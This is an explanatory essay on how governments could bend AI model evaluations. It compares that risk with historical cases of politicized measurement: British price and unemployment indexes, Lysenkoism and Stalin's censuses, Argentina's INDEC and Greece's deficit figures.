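# State pressure on AI evaluations and model outputs, compared with the history of politicized science

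## How a government can bend a measurement

State pressure on AI evaluation is the use of government power to influence how people test artificial intelligence (AI) models, what results they get, or what answers the models give. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, will do or will say. Governments have long distorted census totals, price indexes, unemployment rates and, in the Soviet Union, genetics to fit an ideology or a political need, and many of their methods carry over to AI.

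States have good reasons to test models. A system that can help someone break into a network or make a pathogen is a security matter, and governments hold secret knowledge of such threats that companies lack. In the United States, this testing is done by CAISI, a Commerce Department office that began as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISSI in autumn 2026. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Governments also set rules for what models may answer. China does this for public AI services, and the United States does it for models that federal agencies buy.

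But a government also has a stake in many of the results. A ministry that has promised safe AI, or a national lead in it, stands to lose from a bad test result, much as any government does from a bad jobs figure. Capture is control of a measurement by someone whose standing depends on the result, and it can happen without anyone forging a number.

### Seven points of pressure

A government can bend a measurement at seven places.

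A government can bend a measurement through its definition, the rule for what counts. China's statistics bureau put youth unemployment at 21.3% in June 2023 and at 14.9% that December, after removing students from the figure, according to Bloomberg News' *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024). In AI, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of CAISI's work, directs its national-security evaluations towards "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI may therefore not test for dangers that officials do not regard as demonstrable.

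A sample is the set of people, goods, questions or models being examined. Rebecca Searle recounts in *Is there anything real about real wages?* that the household budgets behind Britain's official cost-of-living index of 1914 left out rural families and the non-working poor. CAISI's remit includes searching adversaries' models for backdoors and foreign influence, but it includes no matching task for American models.

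A government can bend a measurement by changing the scoring, which is the arithmetic that turns observations into a headline figure, or the pass mark, which is the level that counts as good enough. In June 1986, British officials began dividing the number of unemployed people by a larger total. Radical Statistics, a group of critics, estimated that this lowered the unemployment rate by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. An AI tester can raise a model's score just by not counting refusals, in which the model declines to answer, as errors.

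Staff here means both the people who measure and those who can dismiss them. Stalin's government arrested the officials who had run the 1937 Soviet census. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 and that the head of NIST, who had been in his own job for three weeks, became acting director while the Commerce Department looked for a successor.

Measurement requires money and access. When the British prime minister asked for cost-of-living comparisons in 1903, the Board of Trade had very little to give him, partly because the Treasury had underfunded the Board's statisticians. AI testers depend on access to models before release. According to NIST, CAISI has renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect the commerce secretary's directives.

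A government can distort a measurement by choosing which results to release and when. China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after three months of record highs, as Nicholas Gordon (2023) reported. An AI testing office could similarly release its findings on foreign models and withhold those on domestic ones.

A government can bend a measurement by changing its raw material, the thing being measured. During the Second World War, the British government subsidised the goods in its cost-of-living index. The counterpart in AI is the text models learn from. A government may alter a model without contacting the developer by flooding the web with state-coordinated media, meaning news text that the government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it.

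None of the AI examples is evidence that anyone has applied pressure. They mark where it could act.

The British government held down its wartime price index by subsidizing the short list of goods in it, without falsifying any prices. Wages followed the index, and ministers feared a spiral of wages and prices. They turned to subsidies when union leaders would not agree to hold wages down. The chancellor openly told Parliament that the index stood 28% above its pre-war level in 1943 and would probably have reached about 45% without the subsidies (Hansard, 1944). The cost of everything people consumed, leaving out subsidies and indirect taxes, had risen 38%. The subsidies cost £190 million in 1943, up from £70 million in 1940. Privately, and less creditably, an internal review of 1943, which Searle found in the archives, accepted that the index was obsolete but warned that a wider list of goods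 would reveal the true extent of inflation, and the old list stayed in use until 1947.

### When a redefinition is legitimate

Changes to definitions are hard to police because a change can be both honest and convenient. Suppose a labour force has 100 people, 94 with jobs and 6 without, so the unemployment rate is 6%. *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994* (Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb) sets out the American definition, which counts jobless people as unemployed only if they have actively looked for work in the past four weeks or have been laid off and expect to be recalled. If two of the six give up looking, they no longer count as unemployed or as part of the labour force, and the rate falls to 4 in 98, or 4.1%, even though nobody has found work.

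A government can also lower the unemployment figure by changing the definition of unemployment. If the old definition included everyone who wanted a job and the new one requires a recent search, people who want work but haven't recently looked for it drop out of the count the day the change takes effect. The new definition may be defensible, since a search is easier to verify than a wish, so its merits don't settle whether the change was honest. The way the change was made is better evidence. The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) leaves the choice of methods to statisticians, not ministers, and requires them to warn users before a change, explain its nature and extent, and recalculate past figures on the new basis where possible. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Methods changes and official statistics* recommends running the old and new methods side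 by side so that anyone can compare them, and suggests that statisticians explain which options they rejected.

The 1994 redesign of the American unemployment survey came close to this model. For 18 months, officials tested the new questionnaire on about 12,000 households a month while the old survey continued. In 1993 the new method gave an unemployment rate half a percentage point higher on average, and officials published that unflattering difference when they made the change. Some of the early estimates later proved inaccurate, and the statistics bureau added a warning to the article that reported them.

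China handled its revision less well, though the bureau did give reasons. *NBS suspends release of youth unemployment rate* (Cheng, 2023) reports that the bureau wanted to study whether students looking for work before graduation belonged in the figure, and that its spokesman pointed out that more than 65 million people aged 16 to 24 were students. The question was reasonable, but the bureau withdrew the old series before it had a new one, and when the new rate appeared, economists still lacked past figures calculated the same way. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of the drop from 21.3% to 14.9% came from the new formula and how much from changes in employment.

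Britain's changes to its unemployment count in the 1980s are harder to judge. Radical Statistics lists twenty changes between 1979 and 1988 that affected the count, and nearly all of those with an estimated effect lowered it. The largest single redefinition, a switch in October 1982 from counting people on a register to counting people claiming benefit, removed 170,000 to 190,000 people. In reply to an opposition member, a minister said that nine changes since 1979 had been big enough to require recalculating the series, and that the details had been published (Hansard, 1996). The minister added that a separate survey, which had used one international definition since 1984, showed broadly similar trends. This is a fairly good answer on procedure, but it doesn't explain why the changes so rarely raised the count.

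### Values that guide and values that replace evidence

A sceptic may reply that the figures were never free of value judgements. Somebody has to decide whether a student seeking work counts as unemployed, and the facts alone can't settle it. The designers of the British price index left out alcohol and gave tobacco a small weight, which Searle reads as a moral judgement about how workers ought to spend their money. If values enter every measurement, then people who call one "politicised" may only be objecting to values they don't share.

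In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that science needs values throughout, but that they must be limited to certain roles at certain points. A value has an indirect role when it helps decide how much evidence is enough, given the harm an error would do. It has a direct role when it is the reason for the choice. Her *Scientific Integrity in a Politicized World* (2014) illustrates the difference with a woman in her forties who declines yearly mammograms because the evidence of benefit looks too weak to outweigh the radiation risk. The woman's values play an indirect role because better evidence would change her mind, but they would play a direct role if she refused X-rays regardless of the evidence.

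Values can acceptably play a direct role when people choose what to study or rule out cruel experiments, but not when they read the data or pick a method because it guarantees the answer they want. Douglas's example of such a method is using animals insensitive to oestrogen to test whether a chemical mimics it. The AI equivalent would be a test for dangerous knowledge whose questions are too garbled for any model to answer.

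So a government may decide that AI-assisted weapons matter more than AI-assisted fraud, and may demand strong proof before it restricts a product, but it may not treat its wish for a safe or patriotic model as evidence that the model is one. A University of Notre Dame summary of the debate credits another philosopher, Kevin Elliott, with showing how hard the two roles are to tell apart. For example, an official who finds the evidence "not yet sufficient" every time it is unwelcome claims to be setting a standard of proof (the indirect role) but is rejecting evidence because of what it shows (the direct role).

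### The reversal test

An official who has let a wish take the place of evidence can be identified only over several cases, or in one imagined case. A standard of proof based on the consequences of errors is set before the result comes in and does not change with it, whereas a judgment based on a wish depends on the result. The reversal test is therefore to imagine the opposite result, with the same method and quality of evidence, and consider whether the government would have intervened in the same way.

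Psychologists have tried something similar on individuals. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had people imagine the opposite possibility while weighing evidence on a social issue. Participants asked themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had supported the other side (the instruction is reproduced in Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias*, 2017). This reduced bias more than telling people to be fair, which seems to do little because people already think they are being fair.

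The test also detects selective criticism that is correct, which an inquiry into errors would miss. Robert MacCoun's *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998) describes an experiment in which expert reviewers received manuscripts with identical methods but different results. Reviewers were more likely to spot a genuine typographical mistake when the result was unwelcome. Their criticism was correct, but they would probably not have made it of a paper they liked. A minister who finds a real flaw in an awkward statistic might likewise have overlooked it in a welcome one.

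The British government's response to problems with its price index changed when the index changed direction. While the index was rising, up to 1920, it pushed up wages and the cost of the war, and Parliament and government pressed for an inquiry into whether it exaggerated inflation. It then fell for fourteen years, and each drop of five points saved the Treasury £1.25 million a year on the civil service alone. When two of the country's leading statisticians told the cabinet in 1931 that the index needed urgent revision, ministers put the matter off. Prices began to rise in 1934, and in 1936 the government announced a new survey. Searle infers that the savings help to explain the delay. The cabinet said it feared unsettling industrial relations, which was not unreasonable in 1931. Employers and unions also attacked the index when it moved against them.

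Most cases have no such record, and this is the test's chief weakness. It depends on the officials' motive and on what they would have done in different circumstances, and outsiders can observe neither. Outsiders can check indirect evidence, such as whether the officials set the rule before they saw the result and how they treated the last result that suited them. Douglas adds two signs: political rewriting of scientists' findings and a persistent failure to answer pointed criticism. Such evidence can make a charge more or less likely, but it seldom proves it.

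Unequal scrutiny can also be right. A surprising result deserves more checking than an expected one, and some mistakes cost more than others. MacCoun gives a formula for the second point. If *u*(FP) is the cost of a false alarm and *u*(FN) the cost of a miss, one should act once the probability of the hypothesis exceeds

*p** = *u*(FP) / [*u*(FN) + *u*(FP)].

Suppose that missing a model that can help build a weapon is nine times as bad as wrongly holding back a harmless one. The threshold for holding back a model is then a 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, probability that it is dangerous, so a tester can consistently act on modest evidence of danger while demanding strong evidence of safety. MacCoun cautions that a difference in the harm from each kind of error can justify different decisions on the same evidence, but does not justify reading that evidence as stronger or weaker. An office that applies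 the 10% threshold to foreign models and a 50% threshold to domestic ones would need to show that the harms from errors also differ between the two groups.

Finally, a government or a tester can avoid having to reverse or explain away an unwelcome result by never looking for it. Douglas points out that a government can decline to fund an unwelcome topic without interfering in any scientist's work. MacCoun cites a bill in the US Congress that would have barred federal agencies from funding any study involving the legalisation of drugs.

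### Building and testing a language model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. Political content can enter at each stage of building the model and when someone tests it.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and discard what they judge to be junk, duplicate or harmful. The model then repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The model learns grammar and facts this way, but it also picks up the slant and gaps of its sources. If censors have removed an event from most of the writing in a language, the model has less material in that language from which to learn about it. The developer's filters can have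 a similar effect.

Post-training shapes how the model answers. People write sample replies, rank several replies to the same question, or draft principles that a second model uses to grade replies, and further training makes the favoured kind of reply more likely. Developers teach most refusals at this stage. A content rule (a legal or contractual requirement about what a model may, must or must not say) can also change the model itself at this stage, because the company can write the rule into the instructions that human and automated graders follow.

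Once the model is in use, the company gives it standing instructions on how to behave, which users normally do not see. Separate filters may block a question before it reaches the model or delete an answer before it reaches the user, and a search tool may supply web pages for the model to draw on. The company can change all of this quickly, and it is hard to see from outside. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can run the model without the company's filters and find out whether refusals came from the model or the filters.

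To evaluate a model, testers choose questions and put them to it, often several times because the answers vary. They grade the replies against an answer key, by hand or with another model, and combine the grades into a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. An audit tests a deployed model from outside by sending it prompts and analysing the answers. Politics can enter through the choice of questions and, less visibly, through the key. For a question about a disputed border, somebody has to decide whose map to use before the key can give a correct answer. The version tested also matters, since a result for the model alone may not hold for the product with its instructions and filters.

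The arithmetic of the jobless figure also applies to a model's error rate. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions about a government's record and gets 6 wrong. The developer trains it to decline two of those six, and the testers leave refusals out of the score. The error rate falls from 6% to 4 in 98, or 4.1%, although the model still answers only the same 94 questions correctly.

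## Historical archives: genetics, physics and the census under dictatorship

The reversal test depends on officials' motives, and the Soviet Union left written evidence of them. Its archives began to open in the late 1980s, and historians have since read the letters, edited drafts and committee minutes in which Stalin and his officials dealt with genetics, the census and physics.

### How Lysenko's doctrine became official

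Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, made his name in the late 1920s with a seed treatment he called vernalization. Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn, and a hard frost can kill it. Lysenko proposed chilling the seed and sowing it in spring instead. Chilling does make plants ripen sooner, but Lysenko also claimed that it would greatly raise yields and that plants would pass the change on to their offspring. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky point out in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (2019) that researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied the effect without finding higher yields. Geneticists already knew that the claim about inheritance was false.

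In November 1929 four leading plant scientists wrote in a farming newspaper that the technique was promising and advised thorough tests before farms adopted it. The government ignored their advice and ordered the technique into use in 1931.

The regime's haste is understandable. Stalin was forcing the peasants into collective farms, agriculture was in crisis, and geneticists were offering new crop varieties in four or five years while Lysenko offered them in two or three. Lysenko was also not obviously a crank. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's foremost plant geneticist, helped him in good faith when the agriculture commissar asked. Stalin and some biologists abroad still believed that organisms could inherit acquired traits. Genetics also had an awkward association with eugenics, the programme of improving humanity by selective breeding. In 1936 Hermann Muller, an American geneticist working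 in the Soviet Union, sent Stalin a book he had written that praised the benefits of eugenics, and according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places* Stalin was appalled.

Soviet food shortages were mostly a cause of Lysenko's rise rather than a result of it, although popular accounts sometimes blame him for the famines. He did not run even one institute until 1934, after the famine of 1932–1933 had killed about six million people. Borinskaya and colleagues trace that famine to collectivization, grain seizures, droughts and crop failures. The area sown with vernalized seed grew quickly from 1931, which may have reduced the harvest somewhat because the treatment lowered germination.

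By 1935 vernalization had proved laborious and sometimes harmful. Lysenko blamed enemies, and his career kept rising. The reversal test is fairly clear here, since officials held slow results against the geneticists but not failed ones against Lysenko.

In April 1937 Lysenko complained to the leaders of the agricultural academy that they were not supporting his work. The state shot the academy's president and two deputies soon afterwards, and between 1936 and 1938 it shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members. Stalin's purge was killing people in every profession, so not all of these deaths were over genetics, and nobody has exact figures for geneticists. The link to genetics is clearer in Vavilov's case. In June 1939 Lysenko, by then the academy's president, and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was anti-Soviet and was trying to make it look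 as if the state persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov the next year, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

Even then the state did not ban genetics. Universities taught it and biologists criticised Lysenko until 1948, and historians disagree over how close he came to losing. Borinskaya and colleagues think his victory was certain, because the Cold War made sympathy for foreign science suspect and Stalin needed someone to blame for another famine after the war. They cite a letter of October 1947 in which Stalin told Lysenko that the future belonged to Michurin, the fruit breeder after whom Lysenko had named his doctrine. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, describes a closer contest. In early 1948 party officials were encouraging scientists to debate openly, the Academy of Sciences had approved a proposal for a genetics institute outside Lysenko's control,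 and in April Yuri Zhdanov, the party's supervisor of science, joined the critics. Lysenko saved himself by complaining to Stalin. The letter shows that Stalin had taken a side by 1947, but he had evidently not enforced it, because Zhdanov would probably not have criticised Lysenko if he had.

Lysenko then arranged a session of the agricultural academy and kept the preparations secret, so that most of his critics were absent. About 700 people attended between 31 July and 7 August 1948. Stalin had personally edited Lysenko's draft of the main speech and corrected its political line. The draft contained a lot of class rhetoric, which had become marginal in Soviet ideology by then. In the speech, Lysenko condemned belief in a "substance of heredity" as reactionary and idealist.

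Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing statement, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his speech. Three of the eight recanted at once, and four did so later. Joseph Rapoport, who refused, lost his party membership and could not return to science for ten years.

Within weeks the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. Vladimir Strunnikov, who later headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed that autumn, 66 of them professors. He estimated that several thousand people in total lost their jobs, rank or leading posts. Officials also destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains of mutant organisms, which geneticists would have needed to prove Lysenko wrong.

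Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, but he told the session that his work rested on Lysenko's biology. Other leading breeders kept up the same pretence. Anyone who judged Lysenko's biology by Soviet wheat would therefore have credited it with the successes of genetics.

### The census of 1937

Stalin committed himself to a population figure before the 1937 census was taken. In January 1934 he told a party congress that the country had 168 million people, when statisticians estimated 160.5 million. Tolts (2001), in *The Failure of Demographic Statistics*, cites the memoirs of a statistician who recalled Stalin telling the head of the statistics office that he, Stalin, knew which figure to give. In 1935 Stalin said the population was growing by about three million a year, which would have brought it to about 177 million by January 1937.

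The census counted 162,003,225 people. Ivan Kraval', the head of the statistics office, reported this total to Stalin unaltered in his *Report on the Census* of 11 February 1937, but he presented it carefully. He blamed the gap between the expected and counted totals on offices that registered births and deaths badly, and compared the Soviet growth rate of 1% a year with England's 0.36% and France's 0.11%. He attributed the poor figures from Ukraine and Kazakhstan partly to resistance by kulaks, the better-off peasants whom the state had dispossessed.

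The police began arresting Kraval's staff in March 1937. In September the Soviet government annulled the census for "crude violations of the principles of statistical science", according to von Geldern's *The Lost Census*. By August 1938 the official story was that Kraval' had led a "gang of wreckers" who falsified the count, according to the newspaper report *Russia's New Census*. The state executed three successive heads of the statistics office between 1937 and 1939.

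The 1937 census seems to have missed few people, though even an honest government might have doubted the count. Enumerators were hard to find, some had only primary schooling, and the count took place on the eve of Orthodox Christmas, when many people were travelling. But officials had already recounted 25,000 settlements and found only 4,887 people whom the enumerators had missed. Later demographers have estimated the undercount at 0.4 to 0.5%, or less than a million people. Merridale (1996), in *The 1937 census and the limits of Stalinist rule*, judges the information exceptionally thorough and concludes that the government suppressed it largely because it showed how many people had died in the famine. The census had also asked about religion, and more than half of those who answered professed a faith.

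Some writers have overstated the shortfall. Von Geldern writes that the population had grown by only 7.2 million since the 1926 census, whereas Kraval' reported 15 million.

The government held another census in January 1939. Stalin announced its result, 170 million, to a party congress in March, apparently before he had received it. Tolts, in *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census*, reconstructs how the statisticians produced their total. Andrei Volkov, a demographer in the state statistics service who knew its records unusually well, put the number of people actually counted at 167.6 million. The statisticians added people from "control forms", slips for checking whether enumerators had missed anyone, then raised the total by 1% for a supposed undercount, reaching 170.6 million. Dividing that by 1.01 gives 168.9 million before the 1% increase, so on Volkov's figure the control forms added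 about 1.3 million people and the increase about 1.7 million.

Honest statisticians also correct for people they have missed, but the 1939 corrections only added people. The instructions required enumerators to count everyone who had slept in a building, as well as residents who had slept elsewhere in the same town. Somebody visiting relatives could therefore be counted twice, and the official total includes no deduction for that. Scholars still disagree about how reliable the census is. Tolts quotes the historian Robert Conquest, who thought it worthless, and Sergei Maksudov, who calls it probably the most accurate. These views are partly compatible if enumerators worked carefully and their superiors in Moscow falsified the totals.

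According to Tolts's reconstruction, which other specialists accept, officials also reassigned the census forms of 758,743 prisoners in Russian labour camps to Ukraine and Kazakhstan. This hid both the camps and part of the famine's toll. The reassigned prisoners made up 1.2% of Ukraine's official population and 6.1% of Kazakhstan's. Tolts exposed the altered figures in a Soviet weekly in 1987, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Stalin Juggled Census Figures, Magazine Says*.

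The pressure on statisticians continued after the shootings. In 1967 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev declared that life expectancy had reached 70, but it soon slipped. The statistics office calculated 69.34 years for 1969–1970 and 69.4 for 1970–1971, the usual two-year periods, and both round to 69. Instead, it published a figure of 70 for an unusual period, the twelve months from mid-1970, and later a figure for the four years from 1968 to 1971, which came to 69.50 and so rounded up. The office could have reached 70 both times without miscalculating, just by choosing the period. Infant mortality was also rising, and the office stopped publishing it after 1975.

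### Physics under attack

After the August session, the Soviet state looked likely to suppress physics as it had genetics. Critics accused physicists of "idealism", which in Marxist terms is the error of making reality depend on the mind. Niels Bohr's principle of complementarity was the idea most vulnerable to this charge. It holds that an experiment can show an electron behaving as a wave or a particle, but never both at once.

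Kojevnikov found in the archives that the physicists' quarrel was largely about institutional standing. Physicists at Moscow University resented the Academy of Sciences, whose members dominated journals, resources and privileges, and Lysenko's victory gave them an opportunity. In November 1948 the ministry of higher education drafted a proposal for a national conference against idealism. The academy's president was the physicist Sergei Vavilov, brother of the dead geneticist Nikolai Vavilov. He signed the proposal and added the academy to it, so that the university could not bypass the academy as Lysenko had. The organising committee met 41 times in three months. The university's supporters attended at least twice as often as their opponents and spoke at least three times as often.

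The committee's draft resolution accused the physicists Lev Landau and Abram Joffe of servility towards the West and others of "cosmopolitanism", the catchword of a campaign aimed mostly at Jews. It accused two more physicists of spreading the idealist aspects of physical theories. But nobody on the committee called quantum mechanics idealist, and the critics did not attack anyone working on the atomic bomb. Kojevnikov concludes that the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics without banning any theory.

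The conference was due to open on 21 March 1949 but never met. Physicists have long told a story that credits the atomic bomb. In one version, Lavrenty Beria, the politician who oversaw the bomb project, suggested purging quantum mechanics and relativity. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, replied that the bomb depended on both, and Beria told Stalin. This version comes from Kowalski, a contributor to a physics mailing list, who was quoting an academician who had heard it from a deputy director of Kurchatov's institute. The historian David Holloway accepted the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), and Borinskaya and colleagues likewise write that only the military importance of nuclear research stopped the conference.

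Kojevnikov does not believe this story because no document supports it, Kurchatov had not yet proved that he could build a bomb, and nobody could argue, even in private, that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. The papers show that the Central Committee's secretariat made the decision, and they contain no sign that Beria or Stalin was involved. On 2 April the minister proposed a new date in May, this time without Vavilov's signature. The party's propaganda chief then recommended a postponement but named no date, and the secretariat agreed. In October an official filed the matter as cancelled. Kojevnikov suspects an intrigue by Vavilov, who was apparently at the secretariat's meeting on other business.

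The missing document is weak evidence because, as Merridale notes, Soviet officials conveyed their most controversial decisions by telephone or in person. Kojevnikov's own explanation is also partly guesswork. His evidence from the draft resolution is stronger. It undercuts the story however the cancellation came about, because nobody had drafted a ban on quantum mechanics that the bomb could have prevented. The bomb probably did protect the people building it, and a public denunciation might still have grown into something worse, as it had in biology.

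In Germany the attack on modern physics was openly racial. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, denounced relativity as Jewish and called for an "Aryan physics". In 1937 an SS newspaper called Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, a "white Jew". Heisenberg appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who investigated him for about a year and then, in July 1938, stopped the attacks. Stark's allies still placed one of their own in the Munich professorship that Heisenberg had expected. But at a debate in Munich in November 1940 their side conceded that relativity and quantum theory were legitimate physics, and the movement never recovered.

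The historian Mark Walker argues that it failed both because Stark quarreled with Nazi officials and because the established physicists succeeded in presenting their work as useful to the state. The second explanation resembles the Kurchatov story, but Himmler intervened five months before chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, so he cannot have been protecting work on an atomic bomb. He may well have thought more generally that Germany needed good physicists.

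### How Lysenko lost power

Soviet physicists later used their standing against Lysenko. Stalin had begun to permit criticism of Lysenko by 1952, but Nikita Khrushchev, who took over after Stalin died in 1953, wanted bigger harvests, and Lysenko promised them again. In 1955 three biologists wrote to the party leadership demanding an end to his dominance. More than 300 scientists signed, including Landau and two leading figures of the nuclear programme, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zel'dovich. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser. Over the next two years physics institutes made room for genetics laboratories, where geneticists could work while biology was still unsafe.

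In June 1964 the Academy of Sciences voted on whether to make Lysenko's close ally Nikolai Nuzhdin a full member. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spoke against him and blamed Lysenko's circle for the backwardness of Soviet biology. The members rejected Nuzhdin by a large majority. They voted in secret, so Khrushchev could not tell which members had defied him. In 1948, by contrast, the eight defenders of genetics had to stand up one at a time in front of 700 people.

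The vote humiliated Lysenko but did not remove him. The party deposed Khrushchev that October, largely for other reasons, and Lysenko lost his institute early in 1965. Time's *Genetics* reported that the academy's president, the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh, marked the occasion with a speech about the exclusive position Lysenko had held. Lysenko's followers kept many of their posts. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August session, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

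### Does practical need protect a science?

People often find the contrast between Soviet physics and Soviet genetics reassuring because they think it shows that a science survives when the state needs true results from it quickly. Physicists with false beliefs about the nucleus would have built a bomb that did not go off. The committee's restraint towards the bomb scientists in 1949 is consistent with this, as is the influence their names had in 1955.

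Practical need isn't enough to protect a science, and it doesn't seem to be necessary either. The Soviet government urgently needed grain, which helped Lysenko because he promised it soonest. Its planners also needed an accurate count of the population, but Stalin suppressed one. Linguistics had no obvious military value, yet in June 1950 Stalin intervened in favour of the comparative method that linguists used abroad and against Nikolai Marr's "new doctrine", the field's nearest equivalent to Lysenko's biology.

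A narrower version of the argument holds up better. How long a false claim lasts seems to depend on how soon a failure shows and whether someone else can be blamed for it. A failed bomb test is hard to hide from the people who ordered it. A harvest depends on weather, seed, soil and management, and Soviet crop figures were badly distorted, so Lysenko could always blame saboteurs or promise better results the next year. In 1948 he was promising Stalin 15,000 kilograms of grain per hectare from a branching wheat that others had already tried without success, when ordinary wheat gave 700 to 800. A wrong census total causes no visible failure, and Stalin's stood for decades. By the same reasoning, a government would struggle to maintain a false claim that an AI model writes working software, but it might maintain for years a false claim that the model answers questions about history accurately.

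Even the narrower version rests on a few cases that historians remember because they ended dramatically. Kojevnikov lists five large disputes that drew Stalin's attention, in biology, linguistics, philosophy, physiology and political economy, and mentions hundreds of smaller ones. Some did great damage, some did a little good, and many made no difference to the research. Soviet farming alone is enough to refute the rule that need protects a science, but a handful of famous cases cannot show how often states distort science, or which protection worked when a science had several. Soviet physicists had both the bomb and an academy president who was good at bureaucratic delay, and we cannot learn from the archives how they would have fared with only one of them.

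## Case reports: statistics and science agencies under elected governments

Elected governments can dismiss or fine a statistician, alter a survey or hold back a report, usually within the law, so they rarely need to arrest anyone. They also have to defend themselves in public, where courts, newspapers and opponents challenge them. Cases from democracies therefore leave a fuller record of public argument than cases from Stalin's Soviet Union, but they seldom include the private letters that show what officials wanted.

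### Argentina's price index

Argentina's national statistics institute, INDEC, had a good reputation before 2007, which it had earned partly under a dictatorship. In 1979, an economy minister in the military government tried to disguise severe inflation by creating a separate price index that excluded meat. INDEC kept publishing its own index, which included meat, according to Quartz.

In 2006 Guillermo Moreno, Argentina's domestic trade secretary under President Néstor Kirchner, began demanding the confidential data behind the consumer price index, including the list of shops where the national statistics agency, INDEC, collected prices. The government was negotiating price agreements with businesses at the time, and anyone with the list could pressure the shops that the index covered. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index, refused to cooperate, and the government replaced her early in 2007.

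The economy minister, Felisa Miceli, said the change was necessary and the January data contained errors, according to a news article headed *Argentina*. GlobalCapital's *Argentina* reports that one official said the aim was to short-change international bondholders. Argentina had issued bonds whose value rose with the official index, so a low figure saved the state money. INDEC put 2007 inflation at 8.5%, while its displaced staff put it at 22%, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008). On those figures, an indexed bond of 100 pesos would have grown to 108.50 pesos instead of 122.

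Some provincial statistics offices, and later indexes built from online prices, also showed much higher inflation than INDEC did, so the evidence does not rest only on displaced staff who had a grievance. El Cronista's *Intervención del Indec y manipulación del IPC, los mayores fracasos de Moreno* recounts that most of Bevacqua's colleagues left with her and that official inflation then stayed near 10% a year. According to a column in the Buenos Aires Times (2026), INDEC often kept the figure low by recording an item's controlled price as if it were the real one. The false index also distorted other figures, including poverty. The poverty line rose too slowly, so fewer people were counted below it, and official poverty in Argentina fell below Germany's.

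In 2011 Moreno fined private economists' firms 500,000 pesos each for publishing higher inflation estimates. He argued that their methods were unsound and misled consumers, and some of the firms did use small samples. Opposition members of Congress then began announcing an average of the private estimates, because parliamentary immunity protected them from fines. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina, its first censure of any country over inaccurate data. A year later INDEC launched a new index, which showed prices rising 3.7% in its first month. The institute recovered its credibility only after the governing party lost the presidency at the end of 2015.

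The new government suspended the index, declared a statistical emergency and hired experienced professionals. The IMF lifted its censure in 2016 and two years later agreed to lend Argentina $50 billion, a decision the Wilson Center links to the rebuilding of INDEC. In September 2016 INDEC published a poverty rate of 32.2%, an unflattering figure for the government that had restored the institute. Bevacqua returned as technical director in December 2015, but the institute's new head, Jorge Todesca, forced her out the following February, according to LatinNews.

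Kirchner's government clearly fails the reversal test. If it had only been correcting errors in the January data, some of the later mistakes should have overstated inflation, and Moreno should have had as much reason to fine economists whose estimates were too low.

Some people still suspect INDEC of manipulating its inflation figures, though the evidence for this is no longer there. *Inflación* (Perfil, 2026) describes a fresh dispute over official measurement. INDEC put monthly inflation for July 2026 at 2.1%, while the city of Buenos Aires put its own at 2.9%, but a city's rate can legitimately differ from the national one. *La inflación acumulada con Milei sería 15 puntos mayor* (Carrillo, 2026) accuses President Javier Milei's government of intervening in the index, on the grounds that a newer basket with more services would put cumulative inflation under Milei at 344.3%, some 15 percentage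 points higher. That would make the price level about 3.5% higher after more than two and a half years, compared with a gap of 12% after one year in 2007. Keeping an old basket because it gives a lower figure would still be wrong, as it was when British ministers did it in 1943, but it would distort the index much less than Moreno did.

### Greece's deficit

Argentina punished people for contradicting a false figure, and Greece prosecuted the man who produced a figure that every relevant international body accepted.

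In the spring of 2009, Greece reported a deficit for that year of 3.7% of national income. After an election in October, the new government raised the estimate to 12.5%, and by April 2010 it was 13.6%. Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had spent two decades at the IMF, took over the country's new statistics office that August. In November the office revised the figure to 15.4%, partly because it began applying a European rule that counts loss-making state companies as part of the government. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, then withdrew the reservations it had attached to Greek figures for years.

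A member of Georgiou's board accused him of inflating the deficit to justify harsher austerity, and politicians on the left and right repeated the accusation. The timing alone makes it implausible, because Greece had agreed to its first bailout, and the austerity that came with it, three months before Georgiou took the job. In 2013 prosecutors charged him with a felony for supposedly costing the country €171 billion. Judges dismissed the case more than once and senior prosecutors revived it, until it ended in 2019.

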